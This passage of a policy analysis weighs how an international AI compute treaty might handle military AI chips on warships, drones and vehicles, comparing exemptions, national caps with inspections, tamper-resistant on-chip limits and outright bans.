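Both sides would also have to trust the device. China would suspect a hidden switch in a processor designed by an American company, and the United States would suspect the same of a Chinese one. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source root-of-trust designs for this kind of processor. Each side could check a published design for flaws, but would still want to take apart randomly chosen chips to see whether they matched it.

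### Progress since the 2024 estimate

Scher and colleagues take their estimate of two to five years from Aarne, Fist and Withers. Weaker versions of the mechanisms might take only months. The estimate assumes that skilled states may try to break the mechanisms but would face serious consequences if caught. That assumption fits a ship that inspectors examine in port, but not a drone captured by an enemy, who can attack the chip openly without fearing those consequences.

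Almost two years later, Scher and colleagues were not aware of significant progress and kept the same range. Counted from November 2025, that range runs from late 2027 to late 2030. Fitting the mechanisms to existing chips could take another one to two years. If armed forces had to wait for enough new chips instead, it could take about four more.

The forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* mentions some progress on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees and other projects. It adds that chip companies have not led the work on tampering, though the 2024 estimate assumed they would, and that there is little public information on how secure current solutions are. Ansari's April 2026 ratings put on-chip metering years away from use.

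Small military modules may be the last chips to get these on-chip mechanisms. Aarne, Fist and Withers want them mainly on data-centre chips, with at most limited versions on consumer GPUs. That would cover a destroyer's H100s but not a Jetson in a drone or vehicle. Adding the mechanisms to small modules would mean changing products that companies sell mostly for civilian robots.

### Four packages for a treaty

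Negotiators could combine these methods in four main ways.

| Package | Who bears the cost | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Plain exemption for small units | Other states, which must rely on intelligence and whistleblowers | One ship adapts a model beyond the limit, or many train one together |
| Exemption with a national total cap | Armed forces, which ration chips and open depots; the treaty body, which pays inspectors | Misuse between inspections, false reports of losses, breakout with the permitted stock |
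| Exemption for limited hardware only | Chip makers, and armed forces that must replace equipment | Tampering, or a hidden stock of ordinary chips |
| No exemption | Armed forces that need AI in the field | Secret violations, or states that refuse to join |

The MIRI draft offers something close to a plain exemption. This makes sense for drones and vehicles, whose modules have slow memory and are hard to use together. The case for exempting ships is much weaker, because a navy could run its servers together for months and foreign inspectors would have no declared number to compare with what they found.

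A national cap could take effect as soon as the treaty does, because it needs only registers, seals and random samples. How much it protects depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. A cap of 1,600 H100-equivalents, the total aboard the hundred ships, would make it much harder to train a frontier model but only slightly harder to train one at the draft's own limit. Armed forces would have to tell a rival how many AI servers they had, but not which ships carried them.

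Limited hardware is the only one of these exemptions that could directly restrict what a single ship computes. It might even allow larger units. A destroyer could carry 64 H100-equivalents if the hardware reliably held them to an allowance of 10^22 operations, because extra speed would not help the ship train a larger model. But a treaty signed now could not rely on such hardware for several years, and navies would have to bring their existing servers ashore or refit them. A single design flaw could also disable the limit on every ship at once.

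Abolishing the exemption would make violations easy to define, since any AI chip on a warship or drone would be illegal unless the platform met the duties of a declared facility. It would also be the hardest package to negotiate. Drones would lose the ability to avoid obstacles on their own, and a country at war could hardly agree to that while its enemy stayed outside the treaty. The MIRI draft would deny AI chips to countries that do not join, which gives them a reason to sign, though a much weaker one for a state that makes its own chips.

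A treaty could apply different packages to different kinds of equipment. It could exempt small modules whose chips fall below a performance limit, put servers on ships and aircraft under a national cap with inspections in port, and require large container clusters to stay in declared facilities. It could also raise the cap for states that switched to limited hardware, once inspectors had tested that hardware. The boundaries between categories would cause disputes, and a navy might replace a few servers with hundreds of modules to stay under the cap. Slow memory and links would make those modules poor substitutes for servers in training, but they could still do much of the navy's inference.
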